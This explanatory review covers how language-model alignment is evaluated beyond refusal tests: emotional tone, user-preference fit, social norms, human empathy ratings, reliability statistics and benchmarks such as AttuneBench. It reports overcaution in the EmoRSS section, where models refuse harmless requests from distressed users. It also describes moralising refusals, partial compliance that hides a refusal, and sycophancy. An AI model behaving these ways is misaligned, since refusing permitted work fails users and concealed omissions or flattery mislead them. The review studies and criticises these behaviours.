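# Measuring Emotional Tone, User Preference and Social Norms in Language Model Alignment

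## What is measured when evaluation goes beyond refusals

Alignment evaluation tests whether AI systems behave as the people who build and use them intend. Most of this testing on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, has been about safety. *How Do Language Models Process Ethical Instructions?* (Fukui, 2026) lists the usual measurements: how often a model refuses harmful requests, how toxic its text is, how easily hostile prompts get past its training, and how human raters score it for helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty.

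A refusal test is the simplest of these evaluations. Evaluators send the model a set of harmful requests, check whether each reply supplies what was requested, and report a percentage. Some test sets add harmless requests that sound dangerous to catch over-refusal, where the model refuses something it should have answered. In both cases, each reply is scored as a yes or a no, and the score doesn't include how the model refused.

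Refusals vary a good deal in manner, but a refusal test scores a curt no, a lecture and a sympathetic redirection the same. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) coded the replies of 16 models to 200 harmful prompts, recording whether the model complied, what reason it gave for refusing and how it worded the refusal. Most refusals were explicit and moralising. The models tended to cite the wrongness of the request, which puts the blame on the user, and they softened the refusal more often by pointing to a safer alternative than by acknowledging the person. Li and colleagues worry that moralising refusals may leave people in sensitive situations feeling shamed or provoked. They base this prediction on theories of politeness and earlier user studies, because their own study did not measure users' reactions.

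### A harmless question from an upset user

The failure is plainer when the request is harmless. *EmoRSS* (Miao, Ma and colleagues, 2026) took 512 requests from existing safety test sets, half of them harmful, and put either a calm or a distressed preamble before each one without changing its wording. One harmless request asked how to construct a fictional narrative that may resemble a deception. After a preamble about calm thoughts, Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, gave a numbered guide covering misdirection and editing. After a preamble about racing thoughts and deep distress, it declined to help and suggested a mental health professional or a trusted person. In other cases the model offered reassurance and ignored the question.

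Miao and colleagues held back 128 harmless requests for testing. The share of these that received no substantive answer rose from 18.23% to 21.35% on Llama-3.1-8B and from 5.73% to 22.92% on Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba, so most of the increase came from Qwen. Neither model complied with more than 0.52% of harmful requests, whatever the user's mood, so both would have passed a test that used only harmful requests.

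Miao and colleagues also looked for the cause inside the models. They trained a simple classifier on the internal activations at each layer to find where refusal and compliance separate best. At that layer they picked 32 features aligned with refusal and measured how far a distressed preamble moves them on average. Then they subtracted that shift just before the model wrote its first word. This lowered the rate of unanswered requests by only 0.52 percentage points on Llama and 4.17 on Qwen. Multiplying the correction by 20 on Llama and by 10 on Qwen brought the rate down to 7.29% on both models, with harmful compliance at zero on Llama and 2.08% on Qwen. But on Llama the amplified correction also cut refusals of *calm* requests from 18.23% to 4.17%, so it seems to reduce refusal in general more than it corrects anything specific to emotion.

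The correction also changed the tone of the replies. On Llama, 9 of the 30 replies that had acknowledged the user's distress went straight to the task after the correction, as did 18 of 61 on Qwen. An evaluator who counts only answered questions will call the correction an improvement. It probably is one, but the count doesn't measure whether the upset users would have liked the new replies better.

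### Three targets

Refusal tests leave out three qualities that need separate names. *Emotional resonance* is how well a reply's emotional tone suits the state and needs of the person it answers, as judged by that person or others. *User-preference fit* is how closely a model's replies match what a particular user wants, rather than what the average rater wants. *Norm conformity* is how closely a model's judgments and manner match what a specified group considers acceptable.

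Emotional resonance is easy to confuse with warmth and perceived empathy. Warmth is the degree to which a reply leads people to infer friendliness and good intent, but a friendly reply can still fail to resonate. *MATE* (2025), a study of people's conversations with GPT-4o, identified two ways this happens, through a formulaic tone and through generic validation that ignores what the person said. Perceived empathy is the degree to which a reply makes someone feel, or seem likely to feel, understood and cared for, and it does not measure what the model feels.

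Two replies in Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) show how emotional tone, user preference and social norms can differ as targets. A user says they are panicking about a presentation tomorrow. A blunt reply says they'll be fine and tells them to practise the slides a few times, get some sleep and stop overthinking it. A warmer reply calls the stress a normal reaction, suggests one practice run now, and advises them to pick the one or two points they most want people to remember and then rest.

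Most readers would probably think the warm reply suits a panicking person better and rank it higher for emotional resonance. But if this user finds sympathy from a machine grating and came for instructions, the blunt reply has the better preference fit, regardless of what other people prefer. Norm conformity depends on the group, so an evaluator has to name the group for the score to be meaningful. The warm reply oversteps in a group that regards remarks on a stranger's feelings as intrusive, while telling a frightened person to stop overthinking is rude in a group that expects some courtesy before advice.

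Surveys of the field often group these measures under one heading. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025) reviewed more than 200 benchmarks, the standard test sets developers use to compare models, and sorted them into general intelligence, professional skill, an "emotional quotient" and social value. They report an average correlation of only 0.23 between these dimensions, which is a good reason not to infer how a model treats people from its knowledge scores. But their emotional quotient also covers human preferences, ethics and safety, so a model could raise its score by refusing more requests for bomb-making instructions without getting better at talking to a nervous speaker.

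### Liking a reply, and being better for it

Even with the target fixed, a favourable score can reflect any of four things: what a reader thinks of the reply, how the recipient felt, what the recipient would choose again, or whether the reply helped them. A stranger can read the presentation exchange and judge the warm reply kind, but only the speaker knows whether it calmed them. They may or may not want a similar reply next time, and how the talk went won't be known until the following afternoon.

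Outside raters may not be able to tell how a recipient felt about a supportive message. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) compared support seekers' reports of feeling understood, validated, cared for and so on with ratings from crowdworkers and trained experts. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the median was 0.33 for crowdworkers and 0.11 for experts. Expertise apparently did not help raters judge what the recipient had felt, perhaps because experts attend to technique. These low figures should be discounted somewhat, because support seekers gave mostly 5s, 6s and 7s, the top of the scale, which left little variation for raters to match.

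People may also benefit from empathy they don't notice. *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (2026) tested chatbots that coach people in physical activity, including one deliberately designed to lack empathy. Some participants rated that chatbot the most empathetic, although the researchers thought the difference was obvious and a language model scoring the conversations also detected it. Participants still seemed to benefit from more empathetic coaching, which correlated with their self-reported intention to follow the advice, their confidence and how useful they found the suggestions. These correlations don't show that anyone exercised more.

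Sycophancy is agreement, flattery or validation beyond what the facts justify. People may rate it highly, so they may choose a reply again even if it doesn't leave them better off.

### How evaluators collect judgments

With a rating scale, a person scores each reply on its own, for instance from 1 (very poor) to 5 (excellent). Raters use such scales differently, and many give mostly high scores. In a pairwise comparison, the rater says which of two replies is better. In some versions the rater also says how much better it is, or can call a tie. Pairwise comparison avoids these problems with scales, but, as Lambert points out, the winning reply is only better than the other one, and both may be wrong.

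Either method can produce a *recipient rating*, from the person who had the conversation, or a *third-party rating*, from someone who only reads it. *SENSE-7* (2025) uses recipient ratings, with participants scoring a chatbot's empathy turn by turn across 695 conversations. Third-party ratings are easier to collect. Researchers can also check them against each other, since a conversation can have several third-party raters but only one recipient.

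An LLM judge is a language model that evaluators prompt to rate or compare the replies of other models. Li and colleagues used GPT-5.5 to code all 3,200 replies in their study, after comparing its labels with human ones on 100 examples. Its labels matched the human ones 95% of the time on whether a model had complied, but only about 81% of the time on the subtler question of whether a refusal steered the user towards something morally better.

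Developers use the same kinds of judgment to train models through reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Lambert describes in three steps. They first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect prompts and replies, record which replies people preferred, and use this preference dataset to train a reward model, which predicts how highly people would rate a reply. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its replies earn higher predicted ratings.

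The usual reward model gives every reply a single number, *r*, and sets the probability that people prefer reply A to reply B at

1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

A lead of one point corresponds to a 73% chance of winning. If six in ten raters prefer the warm reply to the nervous speaker and four prefer the blunt one, the reward model fits their votes best by giving the warm reply a lead of about 0.4. The reply gets the same score whoever reads it, so the four dissenters, who may have been perfectly consistent in what they wanted, only make the lead slightly smaller. Training on that score improves the fit to the average rater. Lambert calls such a reward at best a proxy, and lists length, formatting and flattery among the features that raters favour and models then learn. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become too flattering.

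### Reliability

Inter-rater reliability measures how much raters agree beyond what chance would produce. Raw agreement can be misleadingly high because it includes chance agreement. For example, two raters labeling 100 replies as warm or not warm could agree on many of them by chance.

| | Rater B: warm | Rater B: not warm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A: warm | 80 | 8 | 88 |
| Rater A: not warm | 7 | 5 | 12 |
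| Total | 87 | 13 | 100 |

They agree on 85 replies. But both of them call nearly everything warm, and two people who did that at random would agree most of the time too. If A says "warm" 88% of the time and B 87%, independently of what is in the replies, they will both say "warm" in 0.88 × 0.87 = 76.6% of cases and both say "not warm" in 0.12 × 0.13 = 1.6%. Chance agreement is about 78%. Cohen's kappa expresses the agreement above chance as a share of the most there could be:

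κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.85 − 0.78) / (1 − 0.78) ≈ 0.31.

Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, recommend interpreting kappa by looking at the disagreements. Chance would have produced about 22 disagreements (the unrounded chance figure is 0.7812) and the raters had 15, so their agreement is less impressive than 85% suggests. The raters agreed on five of the 20 replies that at least one of them called not warm.

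The same 85% agreement can also give a much higher kappa. In a worked example from Vanbelle and colleagues, two obstetricians classify 20 fetal heart traces as normal or abnormal and agree on 17. They call 30% and 45% of the traces abnormal, so chance agreement is only 52% and kappa is 0.69. Li and colleagues report a real case in which kappa varies while agreement stays the same. For each of five features of refusals, their LLM judge matched the human labels on 74 of 77 replies, yet the kappas range from 0.552 to 0.917. Since the number of errors is the same, the spread comes from how often each label occurs. A low kappa may therefore mean that raters cannot tell warm replies from cold ones, or that the sample had too few cold replies to test whether they can, so it helps to see the raw agreement as well.

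Weighted kappa extends the idea to ordered scales by counting a 4 versus a 5 as a smaller disagreement than a 1 versus a 5. The 0.33 for crowdworkers and 0.11 for experts are weighted kappas. Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. It works with any number of raters, with missing ratings, and with categories, ranks or numbers. Social scientists commonly rely on data with an alpha of at least 0.8 and draw only tentative conclusions from data with an alpha between 0.667 and 0.8.

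### Construct validity

Raters can agree closely and still measure the wrong thing. A score has construct validity if it reflects the quality it is named after and not something else, such as length or flattery. The warm reply to the nervous speaker has 48 words and the blunt one has 24, and the warm reply also gives more specific advice. Two raters who always preferred the longer, more detailed text would have a kappa of 1 on such pairs, and an evaluator could easily report the result as a finding about empathy.

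The remedy is to test the rival explanations. *SENSE-7* found no significant effect of reply length on its empathy ratings, which rules out length as an explanation for that dataset. The influence of participants' general opinion of the chatbot is harder to rule out. Ratings on the study's seven dimensions of empathy rose and fell almost together, with an internal consistency of 0.961. (This statistic, also called alpha, measures agreement among questions, not among raters.) Empathy may really be one thing, or participants may have rated all seven dimensions according to how they felt about the chatbot overall, in which case the scores measure liking.

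Checks like these are far from routine. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) examined 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences, with 29 expert reviewers. Only 53.4% of the papers offered any evidence of construct validity, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results. Most papers defined the concept they meant to measure, but nearly half of those concepts were contested. The review singles out alignment benchmarks, with "harmlessness" as the example.

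Whether a reply "answered the question" depends on the scoring, and "empathetic" is surely no easier to define. Miao and colleagues' main results imply that Qwen3-8B left 27 of 128 requests from distressed users unanswered, but they counted 18 when they sorted the replies to the same requests by type.

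## Studies in which people rate the empathy and tone of replies

Most of the evidence that chatbots can sound empathetic comes from experiments in which a person and a language model each reply to someone's short description of a problem, and raters score both replies. The raters may or may not know who wrote each reply. They may be strangers or the people who had the problems.

How empathetic a model's replies seem relative to people's depends heavily on which people it is compared with. In 2023 Ayers and colleagues gave ChatGPT 195 questions from a Reddit forum where verified doctors answer the public, and had clinicians rate both sets of answers blind. The clinicians rated 45.1% of ChatGPT's answers as empathetic and 4.6% of the doctors', according to the systematic review *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*. But ChatGPT's answers were also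 significantly longer, and the doctors were presumably writing in spare moments. The gap looks much smaller when the comparison is with experts answering readers of a newspaper advice column. In *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert*, 43 mental health clinicians who didn't know who had written each reply gave the AI's advice 3.45 out of 5 for emotional empathy and the experts' 3.05. Their ratings of how well the two understood the reader's situation did not differ significantly, though the sample was too small to rule out a modest difference.

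### Strangers comparing replies

In *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht (2025) wrote ten short accounts of good and bad experiences, and ten online participants replied to all of them. To make the comparison fairer to the humans, the researchers had a panel select the five participants who wrote most compassionately. GPT-4 wrote five replies to each account, and the researchers kept them all. Raters saw one human and one AI reply to each account, scored both for compassion on a 5-point scale, and picked the one that addressed the experience better.

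The 54 raters in the first experiment didn't know who had written each reply. They gave GPT-4's replies an average rating of 4.08 and the humans' replies 3.50. The effect size, d, was 0.73, which here means that the average gap was 0.73 times the standard deviation of the gap across raters.

In two larger experiments, with 197 and 247 raters, about half of the raters were told who had written each reply. GPT-4's lead in compassion over the selected online participants was 0.65 points among raters who weren't told and 0.27 among those who were. Its lead over volunteers from a Toronto crisis line fell from 0.83 to 0.38, so labeling the replies cut the lead by more than half in both comparisons. Raters who saw the labels still picked GPT-4's reply over the crisis volunteer's 62% of the time, compared with 74% among those who didn't. In a final experiment, all 58 raters were told who had written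 each reply, and they rated GPT-4 half a point above the crisis volunteers.

The "expert humans" in the title were just five crisis-line volunteers. Such volunteers support people by telephone, where they can ask questions and use their voices, but here they had to write a single message to an imaginary person. In a supplementary comparison, raters found them no more compassionate than the selected online participants. The results are good evidence that raters prefer GPT-4's replies over these particular human-written ones, but weaker evidence about what a trained listener can do.

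### The person with the trouble, and the label

All of those raters were reading about somebody else. *AI can help people feel heard* (Yin, Jia and Wakslak, 2024) instead collected ratings from the people who received the replies. Participants described a complex situation they were dealing with and received a reply from an AI or another person. The researchers varied the stated author independently of the real one to separate the effect of the words from the effect of the label. The AI's words made people feel more heard, but the AI label made them feel less heard. With accurate labels, the two effects roughly cancelled, and people felt equally heard by both. Third-party raters in a follow-up study thought that the AI concentrated on emotional support and avoided giving too many practical suggestions, which may be why its words made people feel more heard.

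*Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies with 6,282 participants in which an AI wrote every reply and only the stated author changed. In the first study, participants described a recent emotional experience and waited 60 seconds while either an AI or another participant supposedly wrote a reply. Those who believed a person had written it found it more empathic (d = 0.34). This d compares two separate groups, so it isn't directly comparable with the 0.73 above. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen rating from the "human" group would be higher than one from the "AI" group about 60% of the time.

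Zhao (2025), in *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*, repeated this study with a newer model and 272 participants after exclusions, and found a somewhat larger effect of 0.47. Both groups still gave the replies more than 8 out of 10 on average, so even people who thought a machine had written them rated them highly.

Suspecting that an AI helped with a reply can lower people's ratings of it. In Rubin and colleagues' study, the more participants believed that an AI had assisted with supposedly human replies, the lower they rated them. Zhao found the same tendency, but it wasn't statistically significant. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, advice labelled as the joint work of a human and an AI lost about as much perceived empathy as advice labelled as the work of an AI alone.

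Perceived empathy depends on more than the text, since people rate the same kind of text differently depending on who they are told wrote it. Hiding the author is right for comparing two pieces of writing. But blind ratings will tend to overstate how understood chatbot users feel, because those users generally know they are talking to a chatbot.

### Rating the AI higher and choosing the human

Unlike in the experiments so far, participants in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026) chose whose reply they would read. In the first three of the paper's four studies, participants imagined themselves in a situation, such as arriving to visit their father and learning that he had died in his sleep. They then chose between two decks of cards marked "HUMAN" and "AI", read a reply that actually came from the source they chose,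 and rated it on a 7-point scale. They did this 16 or 20 times.

In the fourth study, each participant described six situations from their own life for which they would appreciate an empathetic response, and said whether they wanted each response from a human or an AI. The researchers then picked one situation of each kind at random. GPT-4o wrote the AI replies, and a different online participant wrote each human reply. The original participants returned later to read and rate the replies.

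| Study | Participants | Human writers | Share of choices for the human | AI's lead in rated empathy (7-point scale) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 152 online participants | Research assistants | 57.1% | 0.89* |
| 2 | 196 students | Research assistants | 57.8% | 0.83 |
| 3 | 195 students | Writers selected for quality, and crisis responders | 62.1% | 0.18 |
| 4 | 148 online participants, own situations | Online participants | 58.4% | 0.26 |

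*Overall quality of the reply, including how comforted and cared for it made the participant feel.

In all four studies, participants chose the human more often but rated the AI's replies higher. Wenger and colleagues call this the AI empathy choice paradox. The AI's replies also made participants feel more heard, by margins close to those in the table.

The participants' choices and ratings are compatible, because they chose a source before seeing the reply and rated the reply afterwards. Someone can think a shop-bought card is better written than a friend's note and still want the note. Surprisingly, the participants valued replies even from human strangers they would never meet, in a way the rating scales didn't measure. Workplace Insight's *People put a value on human connection* reports that Rubin and colleagues also found that people chose human interaction when they wanted emotional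 engagement, and that some were willing to wait days or weeks for it.

One possible missing ingredient is effort. Empathy from a person may be valuable partly because it takes effort, which is a sign that the recipient matters to them. Wenger and colleagues found partial support for this idea. In their second study, each extra point of perceived effort was associated with one extra point of rated empathy for human replies and 0.59 for AI replies. But participants thought the AI had put in more effort than the humans. They may have answered as if a person had written the AI's text, or a long and careful reply may look like hard work. Either way, perceived effort helps explain the AI's high ratings better than it explains why people avoided the AI.

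The exact numbers warrant some caution because participants rated only replies from the source they had chosen. In the fourth study, this meant they rated AI replies about troubles they had been willing to take to an AI, and human replies about the others. The comparison also excludes anyone who always chose the same source, leaving 119 people. Participants preferred humans on average, but their preferences varied widely. In the fourth study, 48% mostly chose the human, 26% mostly chose the AI and 26% split their choices evenly. A chatbot that offered a human listener to everyone, or to no one, would therefore suit many of them poorly.

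Several of these researchers review the field in *AI-Generated Empathy* (Ong, Goldenberg and colleagues, 2026) and describe the same combination of findings. People rate the AI's words higher, rate replies lower when they are labelled as AI, and still prefer empathy from people. Because of this choice paradox, alignment evaluators cannot conclude from higher ratings of the AI's replies that people would rather have the AI. This matters less when developers compare two models, because the reader gets a machine's reply either way.

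### What people have heard about the model

Labels also complicate comparisons between models, because users already have opinions about particular products. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) assigned each of 162 participants one of six models from the GPT and Claude families. A web page first introduced the model as the top, middle or bottom of its family. This description was accurate for a third of participants, overstated the model's rank for another third and understated it for the rest. Participants then worked with the model to recreate an image, draft a message for a sales job application and invent funny acronyms.

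Before typing anything, participants given an oversold model rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7, and those given an undersold model rated it at 4.79. The gap narrowed over three tasks but didn't close. The quality of the work rose with the model's true capability and didn't differ significantly with how the model was described.

Morabito and colleagues then examined what had changed people's impressions of the model between the start and the end. A one standard deviation increase in how well the model met participants' expectations was associated with an upward shift of about half a standard deviation in their opinion of both its usefulness and its intelligence. Growing confidence in working with the model had a similar association (0.47 for usefulness and 0.36 for intelligence). The quality of the finished work had no association distinguishable from zero (−0.01 and 0.11).

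That last result is probably overstated. GPT-5 scored the work, and its scores correlated at only about 0.30 with those of human raters, who agreed with one another no better. Such noise pulls correlations towards zero, so quality may matter more than the study could detect. Asking whether a model met expectations is also close to asking for the overall impression again. The experimental part is firmer because the study randomly assigned the description each participant saw.

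None of the tasks involved emotional support, so the results bear only indirectly on tone. The effects were largest on the acronyms, which, like empathy, have no correct answer. But everyone did the acronyms last, so the effect may have built up over the session. Morabito and colleagues recommend either hiding the model's identity from raters or measuring raters' expectations and adjusting for them. Either precaution seems worth taking in a study of tone.

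### How much emotion people want

*How Would You Like Your AI to Respond?* (Huang, Xu and Hong, 2026) examined how much empathy people want in a reply, whereas the comparisons between humans and AI tend to assume that more is better. The researchers showed 51 participants three chatbot replies to each of 12 life situations, including a promotion, a breakup and the death of a loved one. One reply was factual, one was moderately emotional and one was deeply emotional. The researchers kept length and the amount of advice as similar as they could, which removes two of the most likely alternative explanations for differences in ratings.

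Preferences varied with the situation. People more often wanted deep emotion in replies about a promotion or a dream job offer, and a moderate tone in replies about regret over past mistakes. The breakup drew relatively more votes for moderate and unemotional replies. But with so few participants, no two situations differed significantly after Huang and colleagues corrected for the number of comparisons. The study supports the claim that the situation matters, but doesn't show which tone suits which situation. Men's and women's preferences didn't differ significantly.

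Mean satisfaction was almost the same for moderate replies (7.98) and deep ones (7.96), and much lower for factual ones (4.96). But the standard deviation was 2.18 for deep replies and 1.32 for moderate ones, because some people loved the deep replies and others found them exaggerated or artificial. This spread matters for user-preference fit, and a mean score doesn't show it. After seeing the examples, 14 participants wanted more emotion than before, and nine switched their preference from deep to moderate replies.

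### Ways of declining a request

Tone also matters when a model declines a request. In Zheng, Hu and colleagues' *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), 480 participants rated eight replies each, or 3,840 in all. Each request came with a motive for the participant to adopt. For example, someone asking for classic jokes might be compiling a light-hearted coffee table book or looking for material to rework into insults.

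Each reply followed one of five strategies: direct refusal (no reason given), explained refusal, redirection (declining and offering a safer topic), partial compliance, or full compliance. Partially compliant replies discussed the subject in general terms, without usable detail, and did not state that anything was left out. Participants then rated qualities such as helpfulness, satisfaction, transparency and frustration on 7-point scales.

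Participants responded best to partial compliance among the four ways of declining. Compared with a full answer, it lowered positive perceptions less than half as much as a direct refusal did. Whether the reply matched participants' expectations explained their perceptions far better than their assigned motive, which made little difference overall.

Zheng and colleagues also had five reward models and GPT-4o evaluate the replies. These models often ranked partial compliance last among the ways of declining, and several ranked direct refusal first when the motive was malicious. Nine language models rarely used partial compliance without being told to. Zheng and colleagues conclude that training makes models less likely to refuse in the ways people like, and they recommend partial compliance as a design principle.

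The first half of that is well supported. The recommendation is more doubtful, because participants liked full compliance best, even when they were playing someone with harmful intentions. If their ratings were the standard, the model should have helped. Partial compliance also conceals a refusal in a reply that looks cooperative, yet participants rated it as more transparent than an open "no". They may have liked it partly because they didn't realise that anything was missing. Someone with a real and urgent question could go away thinking they had the whole answer, and so might be worse off despite the reply's pleasant tone and high rating. The participants had no way to notice this, because they were acting out a role with nothing at stake.

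### Crowd wisdom and placebos

Mark Thornton, a psychologist at Dartmouth College, explains the human-versus-AI results without crediting the models with superhuman ability. *Reframing the Performance and Ethics of Empathic AI* (Thornton, 2026) first compares the results to the wisdom of crowds. At a 1906 livestock fair described by Francis Galton, hundreds of people guessed the weight of a cow, and their average guess was remarkably close. If individual guesses have independent errors with a standard deviation of σ, the average of *n* guesses misses by about σ/√n, so 100 people who are typically 40 kilos out will together be about 4 kilos out. Language models learn from the writing of an enormous number of people, which Thornton says "wears off the sharp edges" of individual responses (*Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI*, Association for Psychological Science). On this account, the model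 produces something like a typical good reply, free of any one person's clumsiness.

If AI replies are rated higher because they avoid blunders, they should beat ordinary writers by a wide margin and good writers by a small one. Wenger and colleagues found that AI replies scored 0.83 points higher than replies by research assistants, but only 0.18 points higher than replies by selected writers and crisis responders. Ovsyannikova and colleagues found a sizeable lead even over writers selected in a similar way, which doesn't fit this explanation as well.

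The analogy is also weak because the cow had a weight that could be measured, while these replies were judged only by whether other people liked them. The replies may instead do well with raters because training on human preferences rewarded the model for pleasing them, an effect that averaging alone wouldn't produce. An experiment could separate the two explanations by comparing a model before and after preference training, or by including a blend of several human replies among those rated. None of the studies here did either.

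Recipients also rated the AI's replies higher, which partly answers Thornton's description of the evidence as the judgment of third-party raters. Yin and colleagues' participants felt more heard by the AI's words when the replies concerned their own lives, as did participants in Wenger and colleagues' fourth study, who knew which reply came from the AI. The advantage seems fragile, though, because accurate labels erased it in Yin and colleagues' study and left about a quarter of a point in Wenger and colleagues'.

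The second comparison is with placebos. A sugar pill can relieve pain, but a doctor may still have good reasons not to prescribe it. Thornton argues that even clear benefits may not justify adopting empathic AI. Rubin and colleagues' results fit the comparison, since part of the comfort came from a belief about who was speaking. But recipients in Wenger and colleagues' study felt heard without any false belief about the source, so if something is wrong with this comfort, it need not be deception. *In praise of empathic AI* (Inzlicht, Cameron and colleagues, 2024) argues that AI expressions of empathy could improve human welfare, despite serious pitfalls. The disagreement is about whether feeling heard is worth having when nobody has heard you. More ratings won't settle that, although they could establish how large the benefit is and how long it lasts.

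### One message at a time

Rating a single written reply is a reasonable test of how a first message comes across, and random assignment lets researchers conclude that the label or the wording caused the difference. These ratings are much less informative about how a model comes across over repeated conversations. Someone who reads one reply can't tell that the model opens every reply the same way, and a phrase that sounded caring at first may sound formulaic by the tenth conversation. Wenger and colleagues also asked mostly for positive judgments, so a participant who felt both comforted and faintly disturbed had no way to record the second feeling.

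This format disadvantages the human responders more than the AI. These experiments mostly compared the AI with strangers or paid helpers, whereas most people take serious problems to someone who knows them. Cameron, in Penn State's *Q&A* (2026), suggests that people might accept less skilful empathy from a close friend for the sake of the connection, but calls this an open question. Friends can also phone, visit or sit with someone in silence. Even in writing, a person would often begin by asking what happened, and raters who see only one message can't credit what would have followed.

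## Benchmarks of emotional skill in conversation

Each of those studies needed people to rate its own set of replies. A benchmark fixes the tasks and the scoring in advance, so developers can test new models on it and compare the results. This is easiest when every task has an answer key.

### Tests with an answer key

Psychologists test people's emotional intelligence with multiple-choice questions about short stories. In an example from *Can Large Language Models reason about emotions like humans?*, Alex is walking home from work and suddenly feels fear, and the test-taker picks the most likely cause. The correct answer is footsteps in a dark alley, not a dog barking behind a fence.

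Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025), in *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, gave five emotional intelligence tests to six models, including ChatGPT-4, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek V3. The models took each test ten times and averaged 81%. The people in the tests' original validation studies, mostly students and online workers, averaged 56%.

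| Test | Task | Models | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situational Test of Emotion Understanding | Say what someone probably feels, or why | 78% | 60% |
| Geneva Emotion Knowledge Test | Name the two emotions in a longer story | 85% | 67% |
| Situational Test of Emotion Management | Pick the most effective action for an upset person | 78% | 52% |
| Geneva Emotional Competence Test, regulation | Pick helpful thoughts when upset at work | 86% | 56% |
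| Geneva Emotional Competence Test, management | Pick what to do about someone else's emotion at work | 75% | 45% |

The models may have seen some of the questions before, since three of the tests are online in full. But memory probably doesn't fully explain their results, because ChatGPT-4 also wrote new versions of all five tests. Across 467 participants, the new versions were about as hard overall as the originals, and people's scores on the two versions correlated at 0.46.

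These models clearly know a good deal about emotions, but a high score is weak evidence that their replies would suit a real user. The stories spell out the situation, whereas a user may mention the cause in passing or not at all. The test also supplies the possible answers, so a model doesn't have to find the words, choose a tone or decide when to stop. In one question, a colleague who is losing his job starts to cry ten minutes before you have a meeting. The options include listening for a while at the risk of being late, and cancelling the meeting to start on the handover.

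The answer keys also come from expert judgment or psychological theory, not from the person in the story. A model can therefore get full marks by knowing what people tend to feel, even though a particular person may feel differently. For example, someone who was once bitten may fear the dog more than the footsteps.

Samuel Paech's EQ-Bench (2023) was an early test of emotional intelligence built for language models. Models read a synthetic dialogue and judged which emotions were present and how strong they were. Lubrano, Sayed and colleagues object in *AttuneBench* (2026) that EQ-Bench scores correlate strongly with scores on general reasoning tests, so it is unclear whether the benchmark isolates emotional skill. *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a later version, EQ-Bench 3, which uses role-played conversations about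 problems such as relationship conflicts.

### Conversations annotated by the people who had them

For AttuneBench, Lubrano and colleagues recruited 11 adults in the United States, all native English speakers. Five reported a diagnosis such as anxiety, depression, autism or ADHD. The participants had 200 conversations in total with chatbots on assigned topics such as debt, siblings and breakups. Most conversations lasted five or six exchanges.

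Before each conversation, participants rated their mood on a standard scale of 20 words, such as "inspired", "nervous" and "ashamed". They then talked to one of eight models without knowing which, and could label any turn where their mood shifted. Afterwards they rated their mood again and answered at least ten yes/no questions about each reply, such as whether the model gave advice before asking any clarifying questions. They answered each question twice, once for what the model had done and once for what they would have preferred.

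The chatbot then used those preferences to write a second reply. The participant wrote a third, which could borrow from the other two but not copy them, and compared the three replies in pairs.

AttuneBench scores models against these annotations. A model goes through each conversation one turn at a time, predicting the participant's mood labels, both sets of yes/no answers and the participant's ranking of the three replies. At the end it predicts the participant's final mood and overall ratings. It also drafts its own reply at every turn, but only another model, Mistral Large, scores these drafts, and the scores don't count towards the total. AttuneBench therefore mostly measures how well a model predicts someone's reactions to replies that the model didn't write.

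### Scoring near misses and rankings

If a participant labels a turn "nervous" and the model predicts "jittery", an exact match would give the model nothing. Lubrano and colleagues therefore also give partial credit. They place each of the 20 mood words on a plane with two axes, how pleasant the feeling is and how agitated, and score a guess by its distance from the participant's word:

credit = 1 − (distance between the two words / largest distance between any two of the 20).

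If the most distant pair of words is 1 unit apart and "nervous" and "jittery" are 0.1 apart, a model that predicts one instead of the other earns 0.9. The final score also falls when a model misses a label or adds one the participant didn't use. Labelling was optional, so a model can lose points for detecting a real feeling that the participant didn't record.

For the three replies, the simplest measure is pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in which the model picks the reply the participant preferred. Guessing gives 0.5. Kendall's tau compares the two rankings as a whole:

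τ = (pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) / all pairs.

Three replies form three pairs, and tau is the number of pairs ranked correctly minus the number ranked incorrectly, divided by three. A perfect ranking scores +1, two pairs right and one wrong scores (2 − 1) / 3 = +0.33, and a complete reversal scores −1. Random guessing averages zero, so a model with a clearly negative tau tends to rank higher the replies that the participant liked less.

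### What the models scored

Lubrano and colleagues tested 11 models and combined the results into a score out of 100. The totals ranged only from 50.1 to 54.3, but models with similar totals had very different strengths, as the results for six of them show.

| Model | Total | Pairwise accuracy | Kendall's tau | Accuracy on preferred behaviour (yes/no) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 54.3 | 0.637 | +0.301 | 0.774 |
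| GPT-5.5 | 53.7 | 0.538 | +0.024 | 0.821 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 53.6 | 0.646 | +0.338 | 0.767 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 52.2 | 0.450 | −0.127 | 0.817 |
| Mistral Large | 51.8 | 0.517 | +0.029 | 0.827 |
| Grok 4 | 50.1 | 0.461 | −0.125 | 0.779 |

Opus 4.7 was the best of the 11 models at ranking replies and the worst at the yes/no questions about what the participant would have preferred. Mistral Large was the best at those questions but close to chance on the rankings. Across all models and conversations, the correlation between the two skills was −0.097. That accounts for about 1% of the variation, so the skills are better described as unrelated, though Lubrano and colleagues call them inversely related.

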